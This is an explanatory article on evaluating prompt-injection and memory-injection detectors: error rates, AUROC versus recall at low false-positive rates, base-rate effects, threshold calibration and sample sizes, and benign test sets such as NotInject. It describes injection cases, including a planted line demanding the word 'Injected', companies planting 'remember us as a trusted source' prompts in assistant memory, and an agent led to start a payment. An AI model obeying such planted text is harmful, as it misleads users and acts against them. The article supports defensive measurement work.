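# Evaluating detectors of prompt injection and memory injection: false positives, calibration samples and languages other than English

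## What does an injection detector do, and how are its errors counted?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker plants text in the model's input, and the model follows it as if the developer or the user had written it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces the weakness to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which parts the model should obey. NIST likens the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a database command.

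An injection detector checks that text somewhere along its path, gives each piece a score, and flags the piece when the score passes a threshold. (A guard is a broader classifier that screens for unsafe content or actions in general, and injection may be one of its categories.) Developers like detectors because they can add one without retraining the model or rebuilding the application. But detectors can both miss injections and flag harmless text, and much of the difficulty in evaluating them is counting their errors on harmless text.

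The attack can be direct or indirect. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a visitor might persuade a shop's chatbot to write a limerick when its instructions are to discuss only orders. An indirect injection arrives through a document, web page or tool output that someone other than the user controls. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example in which an application asks a model to summarise the opening of the Declaration of Independence, but someone has added a line to the text asking for the single word "Injected". The model prints that word and no summary.

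In memory injection, which many papers call memory poisoning, an attacker plants text in an AI agent's memory for later use. Agents are models that call tools, such as an email search or a payment service, to carry out tasks, and many agents and assistants keep a memory between sessions. Microsoft (2026) found companies using memory injection for marketing. Over 60 days, its researchers counted 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies that told the reader's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The prompts were typically hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, and clicking one could bias a recommendation weeks later. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that memory injection needs only one successful write, whereas an ordinary injection works only while it is in the model's context.

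### Where a detector stands

The earliest place to put a detector is on the user's input, before it reaches the model. The difficulty of detection there depends on who runs the detector. Jacob and colleagues distinguish an application developer, who screens only the queries to one application, from a model provider, who also screens ordinary chat. They treat chat as practically free of injection, since users have little reason to attack themselves and there is no application prompt to subvert. A provider's detector therefore processes an enormous volume of chat, where nearly every flag is a false positive.

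When an agent calls tools, a detector can screen each tool output before it enters the agent's context. This is the natural place to catch indirect injection. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes a set-up in which the detector reads every output. If it flags one, the system either drops that output or stops the task and asks a human.

The remaining two places are in memory. A detector at memory write screens an entry before the agent stores it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) identifies writing as the phase in which poisoned content first enters the system, but Dash and colleagues found that agents typically have no validation step between the model's decision to save something and the save itself. An exception is Aegis, an open-source memory layer that *Utility Under Attack* (2026) evaluates. Aegis runs every write through structural checks,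 a search for secrets such as passwords and card numbers, and a set of fixed patterns for known kinds of injection. The last check is a language-model classifier. Because it needs a network round trip, Aegis calls it only for writes from untrusted or unknown sources, writes to shared memory, and writes that the patterns flagged but did not block.

A detector that runs at memory read screens what the agent retrieves. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), a language model compares each retrieved memory with the current query and checks for irrelevance, embedded instructions and contradictions with trusted information. The detector keeps a memory that contains an instruction only if its source is trusted. Some systems also check a memory just before it affects a decision; *The Price of Safety* (2026) calls these act-time defenses.

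### What kinds of detector there are

Most downloadable detectors are fine-tuned text classifiers. Their developers train a fairly small pretrained language model on texts labelled "benign" or "injected", and the resulting model estimates the probability that a new text is injected. The fifteen that Liu compared have between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on every tool output.

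A larger general-purpose model can also detect injections by acting as a judge, with no special training. Liu gave two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output was an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the first word of the answer. A judge can use information about the user's intention, which most small classifiers don't receive. It needs more compute than they do, and its verdicts depend on how the question is worded.

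An embedding anomaly score measures how far a new text lies from known harmless ones, so it needs no examples of attacks. Software first turns each text into a vector, placing texts with similar content close together. *The Price of Safety* lists this score among the checks made when text is written to memory. The score can wrongly flag a user who takes up a new subject, because that text also lies far from everything before it.

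A probe is a small classifier that scores a text using a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes the text. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports probes for memory injection that reach an AUROC above 0.95 (1 is perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance) with as few as 125 training documents. Running a probe requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of a closed model don't have.

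A monitor of tool-call sequences scores the agent's actions rather than the text it reads. If a user asks for an inbox summary and the agent opens a message and then starts a payment, the sequence is suspicious whatever the message contained. Because the monitor scores whole sessions, its false alarms have to be counted per session, and its error rates are not directly comparable with those of a detector that scores single texts.

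### Scores, thresholds and rates

A detector gives each input x a score s(x) and flags x when s(x) ≥ t, where t is the threshold. Raising t reduces both the number of false alarms and the number of injections caught. Many classifiers default to t = 0.5, but a score of 0.5 does not necessarily mean a 50% chance of an attack. In a simulated banking task, Liu found that the classifier PIGuard gave the top score of 1.00 to a tool output that only confirmed a password change.

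Every input in a labelled test is a true positive (TP, injected and flagged), a false negative (FN, injected and missed), a false positive (FP, benign and flagged) or a true negative (TN, benign and passed). The basic rates are ratios of these counts.

False-positive rate: FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

True-positive rate: TPR = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags. The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of injected inputs that it flags. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged inputs that are injected. Some papers, including *PVDetector* (2026), report the false-negative rate, which is 1 − TPR, instead of the TPR.

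All of these measures depend on what counts as an injection, which varies between papers. *PromptShield*, by Jacob and colleagues, treats a query as benign if it contains no prompt injection, even if it is toxic or is a jailbreak, an attempt to get round the model's safety training. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) puts injections and jailbreaks in one adversarial class. Flagging a jailbreak is therefore a false positive under the first definition and a correct detection under the second, so two published FPRs can differ for this reason alone.

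FPR and TPR also move with t, so a comparison of detectors needs either a common operating point or a measure that does without a threshold. Akinrele and Gowda frame this as the difference between ranking and deployment. Ranking asks whether injected texts score higher than benign ones overall, and the usual measure is the AUROC:

AUROC = P(s(injected) > s(benign)) + ½ · P(s(injected) = s(benign))

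AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly drawn injected input higher than a randomly drawn benign one, with ties counting half. Testers estimate it by comparing every injected input in the test with every benign one and taking the share of pairs in which the injected input scores higher, again counting ties as half. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", because the same number is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR as the threshold t varies.

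TPR at 1% FPR measures the share of injections a detector catches when false alarms have to stay rare, as they do in deployment. Testers lower the threshold as far as they can while flagging at most 1% of benign inputs, then record the TPR. Testers also use other limits. At 0.1% FPR on the *PromptShield* benchmark, Jacob and colleagues report a TPR of 65.3% for their own detector and 9.4% for the best earlier one.

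AUROC is a poor substitute for this figure. The region below 1% FPR is only one hundredth of the curve's width, so performance there barely affects the total area. A detector could catch nothing below 1% FPR and everything above it and still have an AUROC of 0.99. In real tests, the two measures can move in opposite directions. When Liu gave Sheltron, the smallest of the fifteen classifiers, the user's request as extra input, its AUROC on the agent benchmark AgentDojo rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while its TPR at 1% FPR fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. Choosing by AUROC would have meant picking the version that catches less than half as many injections at 1% FPR.

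### Why a 1% false-positive rate can mean mostly false alarms

With the threshold fixed, and the mix of inputs within each class unchanged, neither FPR nor TPR depends on how common injections are. Precision does, heavily. If π is the share of inputs that carry an injection (the base rate), then

Precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

A company's agents might read 10,000 tool outputs a day, of which 10 carry an injection. Its detector has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%. It flags 8 of the 10 injected outputs and misses 2. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 benign outputs. Staff who review the flags find 8 real attacks among roughly 108 flagged outputs, a precision of about 7%. On a balanced test set, with as many injected texts as benign ones, the same detector would have a precision of nearly 99%.

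The table keeps the same day's traffic and varies the detector.

| TPR | FPR | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| 98.4% | 1% | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| 65.3% | 0.1% | 6.5 | 10 | 40% |
| 80% | 0.01% | 8 | 1 | 89% |

Catching almost every attack barely improves precision, while cutting the FPR by a factor of ten raises it sixfold. For half of all flags to be right, the FPR must fall to about π · TPR, which is 0.08% here. The 98.4% in the table and the 65.3% from *PromptShield* are both published results. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, measured the 98.4% at 1% FPR for a detector they had fine-tuned themselves, on test data similar to its training data.

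Shire and Kim also calculated that detector's precision at different base rates from its error rates, using the threshold they had tuned on validation data. Precision is 0.893 with 90 benign inputs to 10 injected ones, 0.431 at 99 to 1, and 0.070 at 999 to 1, the ratio in the example above. The same detector had an F1 score above 0.98 in the ordinary test. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, so it depends on the mix of benign and injected inputs in the test set.

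The detector is still useful at a precision of 7%. A flagged output in the example is about 74 times as likely to carry an injection as an output picked at random, which is ample reason to run a second check that uses more resources but weak justification for an automatic block. π is probably the least reliable number in any such calculation, because operators rarely know how many attacks they receive, and a single campaign can multiply that number overnight.

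### How errors add up over a task

An agent may read ten or fifty tool outputs before it finishes, and one false alarm can be enough to stop it. If a task involves k benign outputs and the false alarms are independent of each other, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − FPR)^k

At an FPR of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task is about 9.6% for k = 10 outputs, 39% for k = 50 and 63% for k = 100. To keep that chance at α, the per-output FPR must be 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k). For example, limiting false alarms to 1% of ten-output tasks requires an FPR of about 0.1%.

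False alarms are unlikely to be independent. A tool that returns the same boilerplate each time will trigger the detector every time or never, so false alarms cluster in the same tasks. If the FPR is the same at every step, the chance of at least one false alarm in k outputs is between the FPR and k times the FPR. For ten outputs and a 1% FPR, that is between 1% and 10%. Assuming independence gives a figure near the top of that range, and clustering lowers it.

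Liu's data allow a rough check of the formula. The 97 AgentDojo tasks produced 339 clean outputs, an average of 3.5 per task, and PIGuard flagged 29.5% of those outputs. The formula then predicts false alarms in about 70% of tasks, but the actual share was 59.8%. Bunching of false alarms in the same tasks would make the actual share lower than predicted. So would the uneven length of the tasks, because applying the formula to each task and averaging the results gives a lower figure than applying it to the average length.

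The same arithmetic applies inside a single document. Many classifiers can read only a limited stretch of text, so developers cut long documents into windows and flag the whole document if any window scores too high. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document with 402 windows, where a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1% per window becomes 98% per document. That calculation assumes the windows' errors are independent, which they hardly are, so the true rate should be lower. Still, the paper found that at a fixed threshold of 0.5 the FPR rose with document length, while the AUROC stayed high. An FPR therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it is per window, per text, per task or per session.

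### What a false alarm costs

In a chat, a false alarm blocks the user's message. Shire and Kim compare this with a refusal by the model itself, which the user can sometimes get past by rephrasing and which later reasoning may correct. A block by a detector in front of the model is final for that input, because the model never receives it. The user can type something else but may not know which words triggered the detector. Each false alarm is a small annoyance, but chat traffic is so large and contains so few injections that a provider has to care about the total.

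A false alarm can make an agent's task fail outright. In the banking example, the user asked the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The detector wrongly flags the confirmation that the password has changed, so a system that stops there leaves the bill unpaid. Asking a human to decide avoids some of this damage but interrupts them. At a precision of 7%, more than nine in ten of those interruptions are false alarms, and people who see that many may well start approving the warnings without reading them.

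False alarms in a memory store are harder to notice. Microsoft lists standing instructions such as "always respond formally" among the things that assistants legitimately remember. Like a memory injection, such an entry is an instruction to the model that is meant to last. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports this problem with an off-the-shelf classifier used at memory write. The classifier separated infected memory lists from benign ones perfectly on the test data, but it also flagged legitimate instructions from the user. Rewording its question to ask where an instruction had come from removed most of these errors. When a detector rejects a legitimate instruction at write, the preference is missing from every later session, and the user has to work out why unless the system reports the rejection. A detector at read can make the same mistake each time the agent retrieves the entry.

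## How is a threshold set, and how large must the calibration sample be?

A detector needs a threshold t to turn its scores into decisions, and someone has to choose it before seeing the traffic it will apply to. Developers often use a calibration sample for this. They run labelled inputs, sometimes only benign ones, through the detector to see how high harmless text scores. Rules for setting the threshold differ greatly in what they guarantee about the FPR, and the simplest rule uses no sample.

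### The shipped default of 0.5

A classifier that labels text "benign" or "injected" normally chooses the more probable label, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. That is the right choice if the probabilities are accurate, the traffic has the same mix as the training data, and a missed injection does as much harm as a false alarm. Jacob and colleagues reject weighting the two errors equally because injections are so rare in real traffic.

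The training mix can also make scores misleading. Suppose a developer trains a detector on equal numbers of benign and injected texts, roughly as Jacob and colleagues did. A score of 0.5 then means, at best, that the text is equally typical of both classes, which is no evidence either way. If one input in 1,000 carries an injection, a text that scores 0.5 still has a one in 1,000 chance of carrying one. The score would have to reach 0.999 for an injection to be as likely as not.

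Even a threshold of 0.999 can be too low in practice. Jacob and colleagues ran Meta's popular detector PromptGuard on their evaluation data at three thresholds.

| Threshold | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.8% | 2.9% |
| 0.999 | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.0% |

They doubt that any model provider would want to block 3% of harmless use. In Meta's own evaluation, PromptGuard detected 71% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, so that operating point was a poor guide to its performance on someone else's data.

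Jacob and colleagues also support testing at low FPRs with a comparison of five earlier detectors. PromptGuard had the highest AUROC, 0.874, and InjecGuard had only 0.765. At 1% FPR, though, InjecGuard caught 20.4% of injections and PromptGuard 12.8%. PromptGuard was ahead again at 0.1% FPR and behind again at 0.05%, so the better choice between the two depends on the exact FPR. Extra training data also improved TPR at a low FPR much more than it improved AUROC. When they increased their own detector's training set from 1,000 texts to 20,000, AUROC rose from 0.981 to 0.998, while TPR at 1% FPR rose from 62.0% to 94.8%.

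### The threshold that maximises F1

A developer with labelled attacks and benign inputs can try every candidate threshold on a validation set and keep the one with the highest F1. Akinrele and Gowda did this with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for benign inputs. Their validation set had 149 inputs, only 41 of them benign. They then fixed each detector's threshold and tested it on 149 more inputs from the same sources and on three collections from other sources.

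For each collection, the table lists the detector with the best macro-F1, then another that catches more attacks at 1% FPR. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are fine-tuned language models, and "rules" is a hand-written score based on signs such as attempts to override earlier instructions.

| Test data | Detector | Macro-F1 | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | RoBERTa + rules | 0.954 | 56% |
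| | DeBERTa | 0.935 | 74% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | DeBERTa | 0.753 | 34% |
| | RoBERTa + rules | 0.750 | 46% |
| Injections and benign lookalikes | Word frequencies | 0.808 | 23% |
| | DeBERTa | 0.731 | 35% |
| Standard injection benchmark | Embedding + rules | 0.730 | 6% |
| | RoBERTa + rules | 0.637 | 12% |

No detector is best on every collection, and on all four the detector with the highest macro-F1 is the wrong choice for an operator who can tolerate a false positive rate of only 1%. Akinrele and Gowda call detection "regime-dependent" for this reason. They found the same pattern in LLM Guard, a product they did not train. It did well on the standard benchmark, but at a 1% false positive rate it caught none of the injections when the benign inputs resembled injections.

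Some of these differences are uncertain. The test from the training sources has 40 benign inputs, so its FPR can only change in steps of 2.5 percentage points, and "1% FPR" there means no false positives. DeBERTa's 35% on the lookalikes is an average over three training splits, with a standard deviation of 19 points. The second collection contains harmful requests rather than injections. The broad finding probably still holds, because it doesn't depend on any single row.

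F1 depends on the mix of benign and injected inputs, so the threshold that maximises it does too. In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) tested Gate, their company's detector, on 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks. The threshold that maximised F1 gave a recall of 98.9% and an FPR of 4.2%. With the FPR capped at 1%, recall was 95.4%. F1 was higher at the first threshold (98.7% against 97.4%), even though that threshold produced four times as many false alarms.

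The threshold without the cap has the higher F1 because attacks make up about 73% of the samples, a share inferred from the reported chance-level F1. At one injection per 1,000 inputs, the same error rates would give a precision of 2.3% without the cap and 8.7% with it. The capped threshold would then have a much higher F1, about 0.16 compared with 0.05.

The F1 peak can also be so flat that its position means little. In Goehausen and Sousa's five cross-validation folds (five rounds of training, each holding out a different fifth of the data), the best thresholds were 0.20, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.65, with F1 always between 98.5% and 98.7%. F1 probably changes so little across that range that small differences in the data move the peak a long way, though Goehausen and Sousa describe the results as tight clustering. Shire and Kim's tuned thresholds in *PIDS-Bench* also vary between training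 seeds.

### A quantile of the benign scores

An operator can set a threshold for a target FPR without any attack examples. They score a sample of benign inputs and choose the lowest threshold that flags no more than an acceptable share, α. With 1,000 benign inputs and α = 1%, the threshold goes just above the eleventh-highest score, so ten inputs are flagged.

The sample's FPR is then 1% by construction, but the FPR on new traffic is more likely than not to be higher. Let q be the score that exactly 1% of all benign traffic exceeds. The operator's threshold falls below q whenever ten or fewer of the 1,000 calibration inputs score above q. The number that do so is binomial with a mean of 10, so this happens about 58% of the time. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) also shows by simulation that holding the error rate on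 the sample to α does not reliably hold the true rate to α.

Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, used this rule to screen web-search results. Their detector scores each retrieved page for relevance, signs of search manipulation and instruction-like wording, and quarantines those with high scores before the language model reads them. They used 154 calibration queries to choose the threshold that caught the most planted pages while quarantining at most 0.5% of clean results. That threshold caught 80.4% of the planted pages and quarantined 0.498% of the clean results. They state that the rule does not guarantee that the false-positive rate will stay within 0.5% on new samples.

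They then froze the threshold and tested it on 300 new queries with three retrieval methods. The false quarantine rates were 0.59%, 0.62% and 0.65%, all above the limit and by as much as 30%. The defence still worked on the attacks it was built for. With keyword search, planted pages reached the top ten results in 15.8% of cases instead of 94.1%. The paper does not report how many clean results the 0.498% was calculated from, so readers cannot tell whether the overshoot came from chance in the calibration sample or a real difference between the query sets.

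### Mean plus κ standard deviations

Another rule sets the threshold at t = μ + κσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores and κ is often 2 or 3. It suits scores with no natural scale, such as distances between embeddings. A developer can apply it to thirty benign examples, far too few to locate a 1% quantile, but only by assuming a shape for the distribution of scores.

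If benign scores follow a normal distribution, κ = 2 gives an FPR of 2.3%. Without that assumption the only protection is Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

P(S ≥ μ + κσ) ≤ 1/(1 + κ²)

The proof uses Markov's inequality. For any u ≥ 0, if a score S is at least μ + κσ, then (S − μ + u)² is at least (κσ + u)². The average of (S − μ + u)² is σ² + u², so the probability of such a score is at most (σ² + u²)/(κσ + u)². This bound is smallest when u = σ/κ, which gives the result, 1/(1 + κ²).

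For κ = 2 the worst case is therefore 20%, nearly nine times the figure for a normal distribution. Scores can reach this worst case if, for example, 80% of benign inputs score 0.1 and the other 20% score 0.6. The mean and standard deviation are then both 0.2, so the threshold is 0.6 and the detector flags every input in the higher group. Two separate groups of scores are plausible for injection detectors, since harmless text that contains instructions may score well above other harmless text.

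Raising κ to guarantee a low FPR is not much help. Guaranteeing an FPR of at most 1% requires κ = √99, or about 9.95. In the same example, that puts the threshold at 2.19, and the detector would flag nothing because scores can't exceed 1. A developer with enough benign inputs to check the rule's actual FPR might as well set the threshold at a quantile of those inputs' scores.

### Conformal calibration

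Conformal calibration also uses a rank of the benign scores, but it chooses the rank so that the expected FPR on new inputs has a bound. Take n benign calibration scores and one new benign score, and suppose that the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Without ties, the new score is then equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 ranks. Put the threshold at the calibration score of rank k, counting from the lowest, and flag only scores above it. The new score is above it if it holds one of the top n + 1 − k ranks, so

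P(false positive) = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1)

This is at most α when k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). Taking the smallest whole number that qualifies keeps the threshold low and the TPR high:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For n = 1,000 and α = 1%, k is 991. The threshold is the tenth-highest score and nine calibration inputs lie above it, so the whole difference from the plain quantile is one rank. For fewer than 99 inputs k is larger than n, and no calibration score is high enough to serve as the threshold. A 1% target therefore needs at least 99 benign inputs and a 0.1% target at least 999.

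Those minimums are easy to misread because the guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples as well as possible inputs, while an operator sets the threshold from only one sample. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) describes the realised rate as a distribution across possible calibration samples, and the guarantee controls only the mean of that distribution.

For continuous scores from independent inputs, that distribution is known exactly. If each score is replaced by the share of benign traffic that scores no higher, the new values are uniform between 0 and 1, and the kth smallest of n follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. The realised FPR is 1 minus that value, so it follows Beta(n + 1 − k, k).

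With n = 99 and α = 1%, the realised FPR follows a Beta(1, 99) distribution. Its mean is 1%, which matches the target. The chance that the realised FPR exceeds x is (1 − x)^99, which equals 5% at x = 2.98%. One calibration sample in twenty therefore leaves the operator with an FPR of about 3% or more, and the operator cannot tell from the sample that this has happened.

| Benign inputs n | Rank k | Mean FPR | Chance that the FPR exceeds 1% | FPR exceeded one time in twenty |
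|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99 | 1% | 37% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 297 | 1% | 42% | 2.1% |
| 999 | 990 | 1% | 46% | 1.6% |
| 9,999 | 9,900 | 1% | 49% | 1.2% |

With a larger calibration sample, the false positive rate overshoots its target by less, although the chance of an overshoot rises slowly towards a half. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of the rate as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), where α is the target and n is the number of calibration inputs, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many inputs.

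An operator who wants the FPR below α with 95% confidence, and not just on average, has to pick a higher rank k. The 2016 paper on Neyman-Pearson classification gives a method. The realised FPR exceeds α exactly when no more than n − k calibration scores lie above the true α quantile, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of this. For n = 999 and α = 1%, keeping that probability under 5% means leaving four calibration inputs above the threshold instead of nine. The average FPR falls to 0.5%, but the detector misses some injections that the conformal threshold would have caught. This method also needs a minimum sample, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out. Even the highest benign score works as a threshold only if (1 − α)^n ≤ 0.05, which requires at least 299 inputs for α = 1%.

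The simple formulas don't hold when scores are tied. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared thresholds for phishing classifiers, a different task with the same arithmetic. The language model Claude Sonnet 4, when asked for a probability, returned only 11 distinct values across the whole collection of emails. A threshold tuned on validation data for a 1% FPR gave an FPR of 4.0% on the test emails. Conformal calibration on 2,000 legitimate emails reduced this to 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

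An overshoot of three points is far too large to be sampling error, since the validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails and the standard error at 1% is about 0.24 points. More likely, the tuned threshold fell on a block of tied scores, and every email in the block was flagged. The conformal rule handles ties conservatively, and a plain quantile that did the same would probably have worked about as well here.

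That caution can reduce recall. GPT-4o returned ten distinct values, and its conformal threshold lowered the FPR to 0.1% but also lowered recall to 56.4%, which Bista and colleagues consider unusable. Averaging three randomised runs per email gave a finer scale and a recall of 73.2% at 0.5% FPR. Injection detectors have the same problem at the top of their range. Jacob and colleagues found that no threshold below 1.0 achieved 0.1% FPR for one of the older classifiers in the *PromptShield* comparison.

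### What a benign sample can certify

Setting a threshold and showing that it works are separate jobs. For the second, the operator fixes the threshold, collects n fresh benign inputs and counts the flags. Suppose there are none. If the true FPR is p and the inputs are independent, a clean result has probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would be a one-in-twenty event:

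(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is approximately 3/n. It is 3.0% for n = 100 and falls below 1% at n = 299 and below 0.1% at n = 2,995.

By this measure, many test sets are too small to support the rates people quote from them. A detector that flags none of the 40 benign inputs in Akinrele and Gowda's smallest test could still have an FPR of 7.2%. Each group with its own claimed rate also needs its own full sample, so an operator who sets thresholds per language needs 299 benign inputs in each language to show an FPR under 1%.

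A single false alarm raises the required sample from 299 inputs to 473, and two raise it to 628. This makes 299 a poor target, because a good detector will often fail. A detector with a true FPR of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on 299 inputs. With 3,000 inputs, the operator can accept up to 20 false alarms and still claim an FPR under 1%, and the same detector passes about 92% of the time.

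The measured false positive rate varies by chance with both the calibration sample and the test sample. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that this rate follows a Beta-binomial distribution, which accounts for both sources of variation. If a team calibrates on 999 benign inputs for a 1% false positive rate and tests on 1,000 others, the measured rate can easily fall anywhere from about 0.3% to 2%, even when every assumption holds. Two vendors who report 0.6% and 1.5% after such a test may therefore have equally good procedures.

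### What no sample size repairs

These calculations assume that calibration inputs and future benign inputs come from the same source, which is the assumption most likely to fail. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) calibrated jailbreak detectors for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then ran them on ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of ToxicChat's benign prompts, depending on the language model whose activations it used. Sampling error with 200 prompts could explain a realised rate of about 8%. The rest comes from the change in traffic, so calibrating on 200,000 Dolly prompts would have given much the same result.

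The shift can be milder. Jacob and colleagues set their injection detector's threshold for 1% FPR on text from applications, and it flagged 1.61% of ordinary chat. A version trained without chat flagged 2.15%. Gate's single threshold gave a pooled FPR of 1.0%, but 2.7% on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. Bista and colleagues give a general bound. If the calibration and deployment distributions differ by ε in total variation (the largest difference in probability they give to any event), the bound on the FPR rises from the target α to α + ε. With a 1% target, a difference of 5% allows an FPR of up to 6%.

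Even a few wrong labels can move the threshold a lot, because it depends on the few highest scores. Suppose ten of 1,000 "benign" calibration inputs are really injections that someone overlooked, and they score above everything else. The conformal threshold is then the lowest of those ten scores, so the detector will flag hardly any benign text but will also miss most injections. If reviewers instead discard harmless inputs because they look suspicious, they remove the texts that cause false alarms, and the threshold ends up too low. Bista and colleagues warn that examples with a confirmed "legitimate" label are never a random sample, since many got that label because an earlier filter cleared them.

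Dependence between inputs reduces the effective size of a sample. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 tool outputs, 20 from each of 50 tools, and outputs from the same tool share so much boilerplate that their scores have a correlation of 0.5. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 95 independent inputs, well short of 299. In SearchInject, a document that several queries return counts several times towards the false-quarantine rate. Zhou and colleagues did allow for repetition in their attack results by treating the 300 queries as the sample, rather than the 1,200 combinations of query and attack. The 95% interval for a measured reduction of 78 percentage points ran from 63 to 94.

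Particle physicists face the same problem, because detector readings taken minutes apart are correlated. *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026) sets a conformal threshold at a target FPR of 1%, treats exchangeability as an assumption, and tests it by measuring the FPR on later clean data. It computes error bars by resampling whole runs of the experiment, which keeps correlated readings together. For an injection detector, resampling whole tools, documents or users would keep correlated samples together in the same way.

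Testing a threshold on the same data used to set it can't show whether the FPR will hold on new inputs, because the FPR on that data is whatever the operator chose. Jacob and colleagues set the thresholds for all their low-FPR results on the evaluation data and say that in retrospect they should have used the validation split. The evaluation data has about 24,000 inputs, so this probably matters little at 1% FPR. At 0.05%, the threshold depends on at most a dozen benign inputs, so the 47.5% TPR they report there is less reliable.

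Goehausen and Sousa object that, in published evaluations, detector developers tune a threshold separately for each dataset and often don't disclose the operating point. In the competitor results they collected, developers published FPR less often than any other metric. Their remedy, which is sound, is to use one disclosed threshold for all 16 benchmarks.

They don't fully follow it when evaluating their own product. To compare Gate with rivals at equal FPR, they re-tune its threshold on the same samples they then score, which they acknowledge is double-dipping. On the 125 samples from BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections, re-tuning raised Gate's F1 from 80.2% to 91.9%. The column comparing Gate with its best competitor includes re-tuned figures only where re-tuning helped Gate. The report is also inconsistent about how they chose the main threshold. According to one passage, they used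 the predictions that also yield the headline results; according to another, they used separate validation data. If they used the headline predictions, the pooled FPR of 1.0% is just the cap they imposed.

Even a large, clean benign sample cannot be used to estimate TPR. A detector that assigns every text a random score satisfies the conformal guarantee, but at α = 1% it catches only 1% of injections, the same proportion as the benign inputs it flags. Estimating TPR requires a sample of injections. The same binomial arithmetic applies to that sample, but exchangeability is much harder to defend than for benign text, because attackers, unlike ordinary users, will send more of whatever they learn the detector misses.

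## Which benign text should false positives be measured on?

A detector's FPR is an average over some collection of harmless text. Suppose benign traffic is a mixture in which kind i makes up a share wᵢ, and the detector flags a share FPRᵢ of that kind. Then

FPR = w₁ · FPR₁ + w₂ · FPR₂ + …

Two teams testing the same detector at the same threshold can measure quite different false positive rates because their benign sets contain different mixtures of text. Detectors flag some kinds of harmless text more often than others, even within English. One popular detector flags 0.5% of educational web pages but 66.9% of the records that a simulated shop and airline return to an agent.

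### Harmless prompts with suspicious words

Over-defense means flagging harmless text because it resembles an attack on the surface. One test for it is NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built around words common in attacks. (This is Xiaogeng Liu, not the Liu who compared fifteen detectors.)

To find trigger words, the researchers ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary prompts, and picked those that ranked much higher in the attacks. The language model GPT-4o-mini discarded candidates with no special link to attacks. Three people with security expertise then rated how often each remaining word appears in attacks, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the 113 words with an average above 3 became the trigger words. A typical one is "ignore", which also appears in many innocent questions, such as whether a programmer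 can ignore a warning. GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three, and people checked that all of them were harmless.

Li and Liu also ran the detectors on benign prompts from two existing benchmarks. PINT, by the security company Lakera, already included some harmless inputs that resemble injections, and WildGuard is a benchmark for safety moderation. Li and Liu report accuracy, which on a purely benign set is 1 − FPR, so the table shows their figures converted to FPR.

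| Detector | FPR on PINT | FPR on WildGuard | FPR on NotInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 53.1% | 93.3% | 99.1% |
| Deepset | 82.9% | 49.0% | 94.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 2.8% | 24.8% | 43.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 0.8% | 17.4% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 2.7% | 15.8% | 13.3% |
| InjecGuard | 4.6% | 23.9% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0.3% |

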